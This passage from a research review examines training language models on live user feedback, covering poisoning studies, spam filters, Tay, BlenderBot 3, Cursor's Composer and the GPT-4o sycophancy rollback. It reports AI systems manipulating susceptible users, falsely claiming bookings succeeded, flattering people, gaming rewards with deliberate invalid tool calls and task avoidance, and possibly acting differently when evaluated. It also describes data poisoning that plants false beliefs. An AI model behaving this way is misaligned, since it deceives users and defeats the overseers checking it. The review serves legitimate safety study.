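No method beat unfiltered training against gaslight trolls. One matched its 21% error rate, and the rest did worse. Ju and colleagues suggest that part of the problem is that the data contain no correctly labelled examples of disguised unsafe text. A classifier trained on such data to check labels learns the trolls' labels for these messages and then marks the helpers' labels as wrong. The example-level filter caught only 12% of the gaslight examples, and 71% of what it removed was good data. Discarding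 whole users gave the worst result, an error rate of 38%, although according to the paper's figures it removed 63% of the troll examples and no good data. Ju and colleagues do not explain this discrepancy.

They also tested user-level trust on real conversations with BlenderBot 3, a public chatbot from Meta. Crowdworkers judged 527 messages from 81 conversations, and the researchers used an existing safety classifier to pick out the bad ones. The classifier did better when each message's score also took account of the same person's other messages. This supports the idea that a user who sends one bad message is more likely to send others, but the test was small and covered rude or unhelpful messages instead of false labels. Nobody trained a model on the filtered conversations.

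SafetyMix is harder than most products in that half of its users are trolls, but easier in that most of the trolls misbehave constantly. In the ten-message example, a troll who flipped only 10% of labels would disagree with the checking classifier 30% of the time, compared with 25% for a helper, and ten messages are too few to detect that difference. The experiments also stop after one round of training, so they don't show whether errors would grow if each new model helped to filter the data for the next.

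### Deciding whom to trust

SafetyMix needs a classifier to check users' labels because it doesn't assume that several users have labelled the same message. When several have, the developer can compare their labels. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) assumes that one true preference underlies people's conflicting answers. It alternates between estimating that preference and estimating how reliable each person is, then gives more weight in training to the judgments it estimates to be more reliable.

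This is reasonable for factual questions, but on questions of value, a person who often disagrees with the others may hold a minority view. Checking whether each person's own answers are consistent avoids mistaking disagreement for unreliability, but it still changes the results a lot. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed highly inconsistent annotators from human-feedback data. This reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. They argue that many of the original answers were not real preferences, because people often make up an opinion on the spot when asked. If so, filtering improves the data, but it also makes the verdict on nearly a fifth of prompts depend on the developer's rule for whom to trust.

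### Users who can be persuaded

Users who mean no harm can still teach a model to behave badly if the model can influence their ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in four settings: therapy-style conversations, travel bookings, advice about risky actions and political questions. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. Each round of training made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and the updated model then talked to more users.

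When all users gave ratings that the model could exploit, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking setting, the tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave low ratings when the model admitted the failure, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In the therapy setting, the model learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted approval for them.

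In real therapy-style conversations, many people would reject such encouragement. Williams and colleagues therefore made only some users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Even when only 2% were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged harmful behaviour in them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

A small minority of gameable users is enough to reward harmful replies because the model can give different users different replies. Suppose 2% of users are gameable, and a harmful reply earns one point from them and loses one point with anyone else. If the model gave that reply to everybody, it would lose 0.96 points per user on average. It gains if it gives the reply only to users more likely than not to be gameable. To raise that probability from 2% to 50%, a cue has to be 49 times as common among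 gameable users as among the rest. Such cues were fairly easy to find in the simulated users' backgrounds, which described people as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The effect persisted without explicit mentions of gullibility, but real conversations may contain weaker cues.

Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. The first mixed standard safety examples into every round of training. This reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, even when the examples made up 75% of the training data. The second used another language model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of its four versions worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the assistant from lying about whether bookings had succeeded, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of booking at all, which the filter was less likely to detect. In the therapy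 and political settings, the filter detected most of the harmful replies, but the model still learned to produce them from borderline cases that got through.

Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, mostly missed the change. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored no differently from the original. A test that averages over ordinary users is unlikely to find behaviour that the model shows to only one user in fifty. Adding safety examples improved the therapy model's scores, but the model was still harmful. Williams and colleagues suggest inspecting conversations from the training data, which only the developer can do.

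The researchers also found the behaviour in larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters. But every user was simulated, and they call the setting for advice about risky actions unrealistic. Their results show that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but don't measure how often it would happen in a real product. They expect paid annotators to be harder to exploit individually, since the model usually has no information about who will rate it.

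### Thanks for failed work

A model can get undeserved praise without manipulating anyone, because many users are polite about failure. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested this with a very small language model that attempted 30 tasks a day in a simulated online shop. Each night the model trained on the attempts a judge had accepted. When the judge knew the true outcomes, the model's score rose from 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there.

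Kongsilp then used a separate model as the judge, which was given only the request and the simulated shopper's reaction. One shopper who had received nothing wrote, "thank you so much for trying to help me", and the judge gave this the top score. In three of five runs, the model trained on one to three such failures on the first night and learned to stop buying anything.

An improved judge first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result. This cut the share of polite complaints and abandoned purchases that it misread as successes from 15.8% to 1.0%. After two weeks, four of the five runs scored between 53 and 60, while the fifth had collapsed after learning from a single failure. By day 60, the other four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although few of their lessons were wrong. They received about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 under the judge that was given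 the outcomes, but Kongsilp doesn't know whether having fewer lessons caused the decline.

Reading people correctly doesn't help if they can't tell whether the work was done. In a customer-service test, customers could not see the database the model was supposed to change. They sincerely thanked it for failures, and 80% of the conversations the judge accepted were failures. After training, the larger of the two models tested completed 4% of tasks, down from 23%. Bad feedback was probably only part of the cause, since training on the true outcomes also lowered its score, to 13%. With three runs each, the difference between 4% and 13% was not statistically significant.

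Early mistakes were especially damaging in the shop. Of the 20 runs that learned from shoppers' reactions, seven trained on a failure the first night, and six of those ended with scores of 3 or less. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it had never learned anything. A model had at most six lessons on the first night, so one bad lesson made up a large share of its training. A product that pools thousands of reactions before each update would dilute a single mistake, but not a habit of politeness that many users share.

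### Noise in real reactions

Real users' reactions are only loosely related to quality. For *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers judge samples of BlenderBot 3's messages. The crowdworkers rated 82.5% of messages without a reaction as good, compared with 89.7% of liked messages, so a like was only weak evidence of quality. Dislikes were more informative, but the crowdworkers still approved of 53% of the messages users had flagged as nonsensical and 46% of those flagged as inappropriate. Weighted by how often users chose each reason, about half of all disliked messages were good by the crowdworkers' standard. The crowdworkers may have misjudged what some users wanted, but a developer who treated every dislike as proof of a bad reply would be training on very noisy data.

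Most users never press a feedback button, but many express their reactions in their next message. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied such messages in two large collections of real chats. In longer conversations, more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, most of it negative. Praise could be misleading because some users praised a chatbot for complying with harmful requests. The automatic detector was also right only 55% of the time at sorting messages into praise, complaint or neither.

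Training on these reactions gave mixed results. Encouraging praised replies and discouraging criticised ones barely changed one model's score on short questions and lowered its score on harder questions from 26.0 to between 21 and 24. Another model mostly improved. Liu and colleagues also had a stronger model rewrite the criticised replies, with or without seeing the complaint, and trained on the new versions. With one set of chats, showing the stronger model the complaints raised the first model's score on short questions from 6.38 to 6.86 but lowered its score on harder questions from 28.0 to 23.4. Perhaps the harder questions already had clear instructions, and the model followed them less closely after learning to guess at unstated wishes.

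*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) disputes the conclusion that user feedback is a poor signal. In its experiments, models revised replies that real users had criticised. A large model fixed the problem in 89% of revisions when it saw the criticism and 70% when it did not. For a small model, theees were 53% and 26%. But when only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, a language model acting as judge preferred that revision in 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. Evaluations that rely on such judges might therefore miss a real benefit of feedback.

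That is a fair objection to relying on automatic judges, but it doesn't show that training on complaints works, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained no models. They also used a language model to judge whether a revision fixed the problem, and its ratings agreed only weakly with a human annotator's on the real conversations. Agreement was good in a second experiment, where the researchers had inserted the errors themselves and so knew the right answers. There, a small model fixed 49% of errors without feedback, 60% when told only that something was wrong and 81% when told how to correct it. Specific corrections are clearly useful for revising a reply, but not all of them belong in a shared model. A filter classified only 48% of the real feedback as applying to everyone who asked the same question, and the rest as personal, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan.

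*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains a model on users' next messages without converting them into scores. It uses self-distillation, which CLaaS applied to written feedback. If a user gets a long explanation and complains that they asked for only yes or no, training makes the words of that explanation less probable. The model learns more from such a complaint than from a thumbs-down, but a mistaken or malicious complaint also influences it in more detail.

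*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) tested the effects of optimising for user approval in a working product. It trained models partly to predict and earn "Love" reactions, then compared them on at least a million prompts each. A moderate version received 9.7% more of these reactions than the original, and an aggressive version received 28% more. The gains were largest in role-playing, relationship support and companionship. The aggressive version also began to end conversations unnecessarily, which the researchers consider reward hacking. The increase in "Love" reactions doesn't show that the answers became more accurate or the advice better.

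### Deliberately poisoned feedback

Malicious users can aim their false feedback at one belief or behaviour. In *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), 200 poisoned examples among 2,000 were enough to make a seven-billion-parameter model accept invented facts. The model chose the planted falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions and repeated it in 93% of open-ended ones. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%, so a routine check would probably have missed the change.

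Those two figures assume that the attacker can write directly into the training data, so they are an upper limit for an ordinary user. Hillel and colleagues report that a user who can only send prompts and vote on replies can also plant false facts, fake financial news and insecure coding habits through hundreds of interactions. A 10% share of all feedback would be hard to reach in a popular product, but Hillel and colleagues cite research suggesting that the number of malicious examples matters more than their share. If so, a large user base would offer less protection than it appears to. User-level trust might not help either, because if only the attacker votes on an invented topic, the checking classifier has no honest votes to learn from, much as with the gaslight trolls.

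Some earlier results were more reassuring. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023) called reinforcement learning from human feedback "surprisingly robust" to its attacks. It suggested that the method tolerates false labels because honest annotators already disagree often. But it warned that developers who automatically train on feedback from millions of untrusted chat users may find bad data harder to control.

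As in the theory, deliberately chosen errors do more damage than random ones. *SAFER* (2025) reversed between 0.5% and 5% of the preferences used to train a reward model, which predicts the replies people will prefer. Random reversals had little effect, but reversals aimed at safety made the model worse at judging safety. At some of these rates, it still judged ordinary chat about as well as before. A developer who knows only that 1% of the feedback is false therefore can't tell how much harm it will do.

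Removing most of the bad feedback may also help less than expected. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) cites tests by Fu and colleagues in which the effect of poisoned preferences grew log-linearly with their share. If the effect follows the logarithm of the share, cutting poisoning from 1% to 0.1% reduces the effect by only as much as cutting it from 10% to 1%.

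Defences have so far worked best against random errors and persistent, obvious trolls. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* surveys earlier work and reports that most robust methods for training on a fixed set of preferences deal with random noise, while work on deliberate attacks has concentrated on methods that collect new preferences during training. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) certifies how robust a learner is to an attacker who adapts to each update. However, its test on human feedback used a simple linear reward model on top of a fixed text encoder, which can fail in far fewer ways than a language model whose own weights keep changing.

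## Deployed products: spam filters, chatbots and coding assistants

Spam filters were one of the first mass products to learn from their users. When someone clicks "spam" or "not spam", the email provider gets a label, and the filter can train on it before the next message arrives. In *On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation*, Cormack and Lynam replayed 49,086 messages that one person received between August 2003 and March 2004, giving each filter feedback as it went along. Filters that judged messages by their content could remove 98% of the spam while losing 0.1% of the legitimate mail.

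### Which messages to ask about

A spam filter is useless if people have to label all their mail. Sculley (2007), in *Online Active Learning Methods for Fast Label-Efficient Spam Filtering*, therefore let the filter choose which labels to request. It had to decide right after classifying each message and could not request the label later. Sculley compared three query rules with random requests on two public collections, of 92,189 and 37,822 messages.

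The first was the margin rule of Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, under which the filter requests a label with probability b/(b + |m|), where m is the margin. The second used the probability e^(−γ|m|), which falls much faster as the filter becomes more confident. With b = 0.1 and γ = 4, the filter requests labels for about 9% of messages at margin 1 and 5% at margin 2 under the first rule, compared with about 1.8% and 0.03% under the second. Under the third rule, it requests labels for all messages below a fixed margin and no others.

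All three rules did better than random requests with each of the three linear classifiers Sculley tried, and they could match random requests with as little as a tenth of the labels. The second and third rules often needed fewer labels than the margin rule. This is surprising, because a learner that never asks about confident cases can stay confidently wrong. Sculley acknowledges this danger but explains that these classifiers start with all their weights at zero and change gradually, so they tend to make low-confidence mistakes before high-confidence ones. That may not hold when spammers adjust their messages to get a confident "legitimate" from the filter, which none could do here because the messages were recorded.

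The filters also requested labels less often as they improved. In runs with about 3,000 requests on the larger collection, they requested labels for about 3.2% of messages overall, but by the end, filters using the second and third rules were doing so for fewer than 1%. Sculley imagines an email program that asks its user about one or two messages a day. The Text REtrieval Conference, a series of public competitions, then set a task in which filters could request only a fixed number of labels (TREC (2007) gives the rules). In *Relaxed Online SVMs in the TREC Spam Filtering Track*, Sculley and Wachman used a variant of the fixed-margin rule and came close to the accuracy of full supervision on this task.

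### Filters more accurate than their users

The labels in Sculley's experiments came from organisers who had checked them carefully, but ordinary users are less reliable. *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* (Cormack and Kołcz, 2009) cites error rates of 3% to 7% for people who sort email on request, whereas the best filters err on less than 0.5% of messages when they learn from clean labels. Labels from a "report spam" button may be even worse, because the provider assumes that every unreported message is legitimate.

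To measure the effect of such errors, Cormack and Kołcz used 80,476 messages from the energy company Enron, which had become public during a criminal investigation. Web users had labelled each message at least twice. Two labels for the same message disagreed 10% of the time, which implies that each was wrong about 5% of the time. The researchers trained filters on one set of these labels, then measured their error rates against three different standards:

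| Filter | Second set of users' labels | Organisers' labels | Combined verdict of the filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, loose fit | 6.8% | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| Support vector machine, tight fit | 9.7% | 6.0% | 5.4% |

The two rows show the same kind of classifier with different values of a setting that determines how closely it fits the training labels. With a tight fit, it learned many of the users' mistakes. With the setting a thousand times lower, it treated isolated labels that contradicted the general pattern as noise, and became more accurate than the users whose labels trained it. Measured against those users' labels, however, it still appeared to misclassify 6.8% of messages, because most of the apparent errors were the users' own. Cormack and Kołcz calculate that when 6% of labels are wrong, a filter with a true error rate of 0.5% could look worse than one with a true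 error rate of 1%. A developer who judges new versions only by users' reactions could likewise mistake a better version for a worse one.

The 0.9% in the last column may be too low. The filters all classify messages by their text, so they could make the same mistake, which would then carry over into their combined result. Cormack and Kołcz acknowledge this risk of "group think".

Users' mistakes also follow patterns. Judged against the organisers' labels, users marked 10.5% of the legitimate messages as spam but only 4.2% of the spam as legitimate. Some of this probably reflects disagreement about what spam is. The organisers counted a message as spam only if the sender had no current relationship with the recipient, which excludes a shop's newsletter that a customer is tired of receiving. In other email research, Kolcz and Cormack found that labelling errors depended substantially on the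 content of the message, whereas many studies assume that errors are uniform.

Researchers disagree about how much worse real users' labeling errors are than random ones. Sculley and Cormack, in *Filtering Email Spam in the Presence of Noisy User Feedback* (2008), concluded that real errors harmed filters more than artificial random errors did. Cormack and Kołcz reply that the earlier study also used faulty labels to evaluate the filters, which exaggerated the harm. In their own results, noise-tolerant filters did about as well with real errors as with random ones. This finding is reassuring about a 5% error rate among volunteers, but it doesn't cover users who coordinate their mistakes.

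Some messages could reasonably count as either spam or legitimate mail. Yih, McCann and Kołcz (2007) call these "gray mail" in *Improving Spam Filtering by Detecting Gray Mail*. Their most reliable source for learning to detect it was mass mailings in which people had labelled different copies differently. No shared filter can satisfy all of those people, but a personal filter for each of them could. In *Autonomous Personal Filtering Improves Global Spam Filter Performance*, Cormack and Mojdeh tested personal filters on two streams of email. A filter trained only on its user's feedback did substantially better than three leading global filters that received no feedback. Personal filters that learned only from a global filter's output also improved on that filter, though by less, so a user who never gives feedback might still benefit from one.

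### Late and missing labels

Spam filters usually get labels only for the mail they deliver. If a filter wrongly puts a message in the junk folder and the user never looks there, nobody corrects the mistake. The patent *Feedback loop for spam prevention* proposes asking selected users to vote on a sample of their incoming mail, including messages that the existing filter has marked as spam. The filter would deliver those messages for the vote instead of hiding them. This is a practical form of the random queries recommended in theoretical work for finding mistakes that a model makes with high confidence, although a patent doesn't show that any provider used the idea.

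Labels also arrive late. A mass mailing may be over within hours, while many of its recipients won't open their mail until the next morning. Cormack and Kołcz note that the spam competitions included tasks with delayed and partial feedback for this reason. In the photograph experiments by Csaba and colleagues, a short delay caused much of the total loss. Short delays probably hurt spam filters too, since a label is most useful while the same mailing is still going out.

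One solution is to act on a few early reports from people who have been right before. Zheleva, Kolcz and Getoor built a system that scores users by their record of reporting spam, and tested it on real complaints. Suppose trusted reporters are right 95% of the time, ordinary users are right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. Three matching reports from trusted reporters are then stronger evidence than ten from ordinary users, so the provider can block the rest of the mailing sooner. However, this also makes trusted accounts more valuable to attackers.

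### Organised "not spam" votes

Spammers have attacked this feedback on a large scale. Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, examined four months of votes at a large webmail provider. Spammers had taken over many people's accounts and used bots to vote "not spam" on their own messages. The filter then treated the spam as legitimate, so the computers sending it could continue for longer.

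The researchers' method groups accounts into clusters to find those that vote in this way. It identified 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts and was nearly ten times as effective as existing clustering methods for detecting accounts that send spam. Its false positive rate was only 0.17%, but at that rate it would still wrongly flag 170,000 of every 100 million honest accounts.

Stolen accounts are harder to recognise than the trolls in the SafetyMix experiment. A stolen account may have years of honest reports behind it, which give the attacker's votes more weight. But attackers need many votes, so their accounts have to act together, which makes them easier to detect. Personal filters would limit the damage, since a false vote would affect only the stolen account.

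### Tay

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot meant to talk like a young American woman. Microsoft said Tay would get smarter as more people talked to it and would record conversations to tailor its language to individual users (Fortune, 2016). Within hours it was posting racist messages. By the time Microsoft suspended the account, Tay had tweeted more than 96,000 times, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

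Two days after launching Tay, Microsoft apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) and blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. It said it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one. The statement did not explain what the vulnerability was.

Some of Tay's offensive tweets required no learning. When users told Tay to "repeat after me", it posted whatever they wrote next, which a program can do without changing its weights. Blocking the command would prevent this. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* describes Tay as first parroting users and later generating offensive conversations of its own. Those later messages could have come from updated weights, from users' sentences that Tay had stored and reused, or from the public data Microsoft had trained it on before launch.

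Microsoft's statement doesn't establish that users poisoned Tay's model, though people often cite it as an example of this. To find out, the company would have needed to save the launch version and ask it and the final version the same neutral questions, with no stored conversations available to either. If only the final version had given racist answers, the cause would have been in its weights. The case does show that a hostile crowd can find a weakness within a day that internal testing had missed.

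### BlenderBot 3

In August 2022, Meta released BlenderBot 3, a chatbot designed to collect feedback, to the American public. Users could give any message a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and choose a reason for disliking it. Meta reported that about a quarter of participants gave feedback in the first few days, covering 260,000 messages. They flagged 0.11% of the messages as inappropriate, 1.36% as nonsensical and 1% as off-topic. Participation was unusually high, perhaps because Meta presented the chatbot as a research demonstration and many visitors came to test it.

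Meta collected people's conversations with BlenderBot 3 and trained a new version on them, rather than updating the model as people talked to it. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* described the new version, BlenderBot 3x, in 2023. By then the researchers knew that many of the users' dislikes were unreliable, and they used methods intended to learn from helpful users while ignoring people who were trying to trick the model. Evaluators judged about 94% of the new version's replies to be good, up from about 85% for the original.

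This considerable gain suggests that developers can learn a lot from noisy public feedback if they have time to filter it. But it came from a single retraining many months after release, so it doesn't show whether the same methods would work in a product that retrains every few hours, before anyone has had time to study who was trying to trick it.

### Cursor Tab

Cursor's Tab model learns within hours from whether programmers press the Tab key to accept its suggestions. Other companies had already used such signals to decide which suggestions to show. Jackson and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis by Parth Thakkar, who found that GitHub's coding assistant Copilot used a small separate model to score each suggestion. The score was based on 11 features, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot hid any suggestion that scored below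 15%. Cursor instead trained the suggestion model itself to make no suggestion when the programmer would probably reject it.

Jackson and colleagues report that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both changes are relative and the two models had the same number of opportunities to make suggestions, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. For example, if the old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 250, the new one would make 790 and users would accept about 253. Rejections would fall from 750 to about 537. On these figures, the improvement was almost entirely a reduction in unwanted interruptions, which helps programmers concentrate but gives them little more code they want.

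Cursor doesn't report how many users took part, how much the figures varied, or whether the new model differed in other ways. Acceptance also measures only the programmer's first reaction. GitHub's *The road to better completions* says the company originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub began to optimise for other measures too, including how many accepted characters stayed in the code, and reports a 20% increase in that figure. Cursor's actual reward takes account of a suggestion's size, which should reduce the bias towards short suggestions.

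Rejections are hard to define. Cursor doesn't specify its rule, but RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Tab's training that records a rejection if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. It would therefore record a rejection if a programmer spent 12 seconds checking a long suggestion, but an acceptance if they approved it at a glance. Such a rule rewards suggestions that people can approve quickly, including those they should have read more carefully.

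Tab's feedback is also one-sided, like a spam filter's, because users can't react to suggestions they never see. Policy gradient methods address this by making the model's choices partly random, so it sometimes shows a suggestion it would usually withhold. If the probability of showing a suggestion falls close to zero for some kind of code, the model gets almost no feedback on that code and may keep withholding suggestions long after users would have welcomed them.

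GitHub has taken a different approach to its suggestions for a programmer's next edit. It says it designed an automatic grader to judge the quality of each suggestion, then used the grader's scores for reinforcement learning, which it calls model refinement. This lets it train on large amounts of unlabelled code without waiting for users' reactions. Fatigue and accidental keypresses don't affect the grader's scores, but the model will learn any mistakes in the grader's criteria for a good edit.

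### Composer

Composer, Cursor's larger model, carries out whole tasks, so its feedback is more complicated than a key press. In each five-hour cycle, Jackson and colleagues derive rewards from billions of tokens (words or parts of words) of user interactions and use them to adjust all the model's weights. Cursor releases each new checkpoint if tests show no significant regression, so it can release four or five a day.

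Cursor chose live training because programmers are harder to simulate than their computers. A simulated user may be more patient or less clear than a real one, and the model would adapt to those differences. Training on real users removes that source of error, but it also exposes them to whatever the latest update has changed.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, in which different users receive different versions. The tests ran behind Auto, a setting that lets Cursor choose the model. The company reports three changes:

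- Composer's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often.
- Users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.
- Latency, the time users had to wait, fell by 10.3%.

The first two improvements are small. Cursor gives no starting values, but if these are relative changes and 80% of edits had previously stayed, the new figure would be about 81.8%. If 10% of exchanges had led to a complaint, that would fall to about 9.7%. Small gains could add up over many releases, and Cursor has enough users to detect them reliably, but it doesn't report sample sizes, margins of error or how long the test lasted. The shorter wait could also have made users happier even if the code was no better.

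These results are also problematic as evidence of quality because Cursor relies on users' responses both to train Composer and to evaluate it. An edit that stays in the codebase may be correct, or it may contain a fault that nobody has found. Independent reviewers could distinguish correct edits from faulty ones by examining a random sample from both versions, but Cursor reports no such review.

### How Composer gamed its reward

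Jackson and colleagues describe two cases of reward hacking. The first involved tool calls, which are instructions to other software, such as a request to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid tool call, presumably because such examples seemed useless. Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately when a task was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward.

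Training can make a behavior more likely even when examples of it are left out. Suppose a genuine attempt at a difficult task earns 1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails, and that it fails four times in five. Its average reward is −0.6, so training makes genuine attempts less likely. Since the probabilities of everything the model might do add up to one, the alternatives become more likely. One alternative was a broken tool call, which training never penalized because Cursor had discarded those examples. The company solved the problem by keeping them and giving them a negative reward.

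Treating silence as missing data has the same loophole if the model can influence which cases go missing. Developers need to check whether results go missing more often on difficult tasks.

In the second case, Composer learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it had not written. Asking is often right when a request is ambiguous, so each question could look reasonable. But the incentive to ask remained as questions became more common, and the share of responses that contained edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

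Tab's simplified reward is also higher for showing nothing than for showing a suggestion that users will probably reject. This is intended, since the programmer hasn't asked for anything and can keep typing. A Composer user has asked for work, so Composer's reward needs to penalise avoiding the task.

Live training is only one part of how Cursor develops these models. For the version after 1.5, Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further training of an existing model, Kimi K2.5, mostly on code, followed by reinforcement learning on a large set of tasks in simulated Cursor sessions. The model developed odd habits there too, such as leaving long passages of its reasoning in code comments or using no tool except the terminal. The researchers monitored training for such habits and added rewards to correct them as needed.

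Little public information has appeared since March 2026 about how live training has changed, and the figures above remain the main evidence. At that time, Jackson and colleagues expected agents to work longer before a user checked the result. Feedback would then be less frequent but clearer, because people would be judging finished work. They were also exploring versions for particular organisations or types of work. These could fit their users better, but each would have fewer users to learn from, so a careless or malicious user would have more influence.

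### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI has given the most detailed public account of a failed update. In April 2025 it released a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's short first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The programmer Simon Willison called it "relatively thin". In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) was happier with the second account, which he compared to a good engineering report on a service failure.

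That second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update combined several changes to how the model used feedback, memory and more recent data. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

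An example with invented numbers shows how an extra reward can have this effect. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest reply at 1 and a flattering one at 0.6, while users' ratings score them at 0.2 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the honest reply scores higher, 0.84 to 0.66. If they make up 50%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.75 to 0.60. The flattering reply overtakes the honest one at about 36%. A useful signal can therefore become harmful when a developer gives it slightly more weight, or when another change reduces the influence of the signals that counteract it.

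OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases but not necessarily in general. It published no comparison between versions trained with and without users' ratings. The two accounts therefore support the view that the ratings contributed to the change, but don't show how much.

The update's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions before release, generally looked good, including those for behaviour. The small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, although staff had already discussed the risk.

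Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, although none explicitly identified sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on favourable numbers over these impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. To reduce the harm quickly, the company late that night changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began the slower process of restoring the previous version's weights, which took about 24 hours.

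OpenAI has since promised to consider blocking a release over problems with a model's behaviour or personality, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model early and give detailed feedback.

### Whether real users catch reward hacking

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk, since a model can exploit any part of the system that collects and scores users' reactions. But they argue that such hacking is also harder to get away with, because real users who are trying to get something done are less forgiving, whereas in a simulation a model that cheats just gets a higher score. They add that each attempted hack reveals a flaw that developers can fix.

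The GPT-4o case supports part of this argument. Prepared tests missed the problem, which became obvious within three days of public release. OpenAI says it monitored early use and internal signals, including user feedback, over that weekend. Without exposing the model to real users, a company might have taken much longer to notice.

But the users in the A/B test had approved of the same model. If OpenAI had kept training on their ratings automatically, the updates would probably have made the flattery worse. Cursor's argument holds only if the reward truly captures what users want, as Jackson and colleagues themselves state. The people who liked the flattering replies may also have wanted good advice, but a thumbs-up recorded only how they felt about the reply at the time.

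Composer's history also gives the argument limited support. The post doesn't say that users' complaints revealed either hack. Cursor found the excessive questions by monitoring how often the model made edits, a rate that the reward had failed to keep from falling. Exposure to real users was useful in that case because engineers were tracking a measure other than the reward.

Users probably expose some failures more reliably than others. A programmer notices within minutes when code doesn't run, and may undo an edit later the same day if it breaks another part of the program. Someone who gets bad but flattering advice from a chatbot may not find out for months, or may never connect the outcome with the chatbot. Even in coding, an insecure function can work perfectly until somebody attacks it. Cursor's claim is therefore most plausible for faults that users notice before the next update trains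 on their reactions.

Cursor's five-hour cycle leaves little time to notice a mistake. OpenAI needed about three days to recognise its own, and in that time Cursor could have released about 14 checkpoints, each trained partly on reactions to the one before.

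## Checking every update: tests, drift limits and legal rules

An evaluation applies only to the version tested, and a model that keeps learning drifts from that version. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes three ways this could happen to a coding assistant that passed its safety tests.

The assistant might gain dangerous abilities. Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with it for legitimate reasons, and after six months of learning from them it could know more about breaking into systems than the evaluators found. Its refusals might also weaken. Most people who object to a refusal are professionals or annoyed programmers, so a model that learns from user satisfaction learns to give way when people object, and an attacker can make the same objection. The assistant might also come to recognise evaluators by their formal, systematic questions and behave more cautiously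 with them than with ordinary users. That would undermine the obvious remedy, continuous testing, because a model that learns from its evaluations may learn to pass them.

These scenarios are not experimental results. The third has some indirect support from a study by Williams and colleagues with simulated users, in which a model misbehaved with one user in fifty and standard tests missed it. Weaker refusals have been studied far more, but mostly in fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a fixed dataset) rather than in live products.

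### How much safety training survives an update

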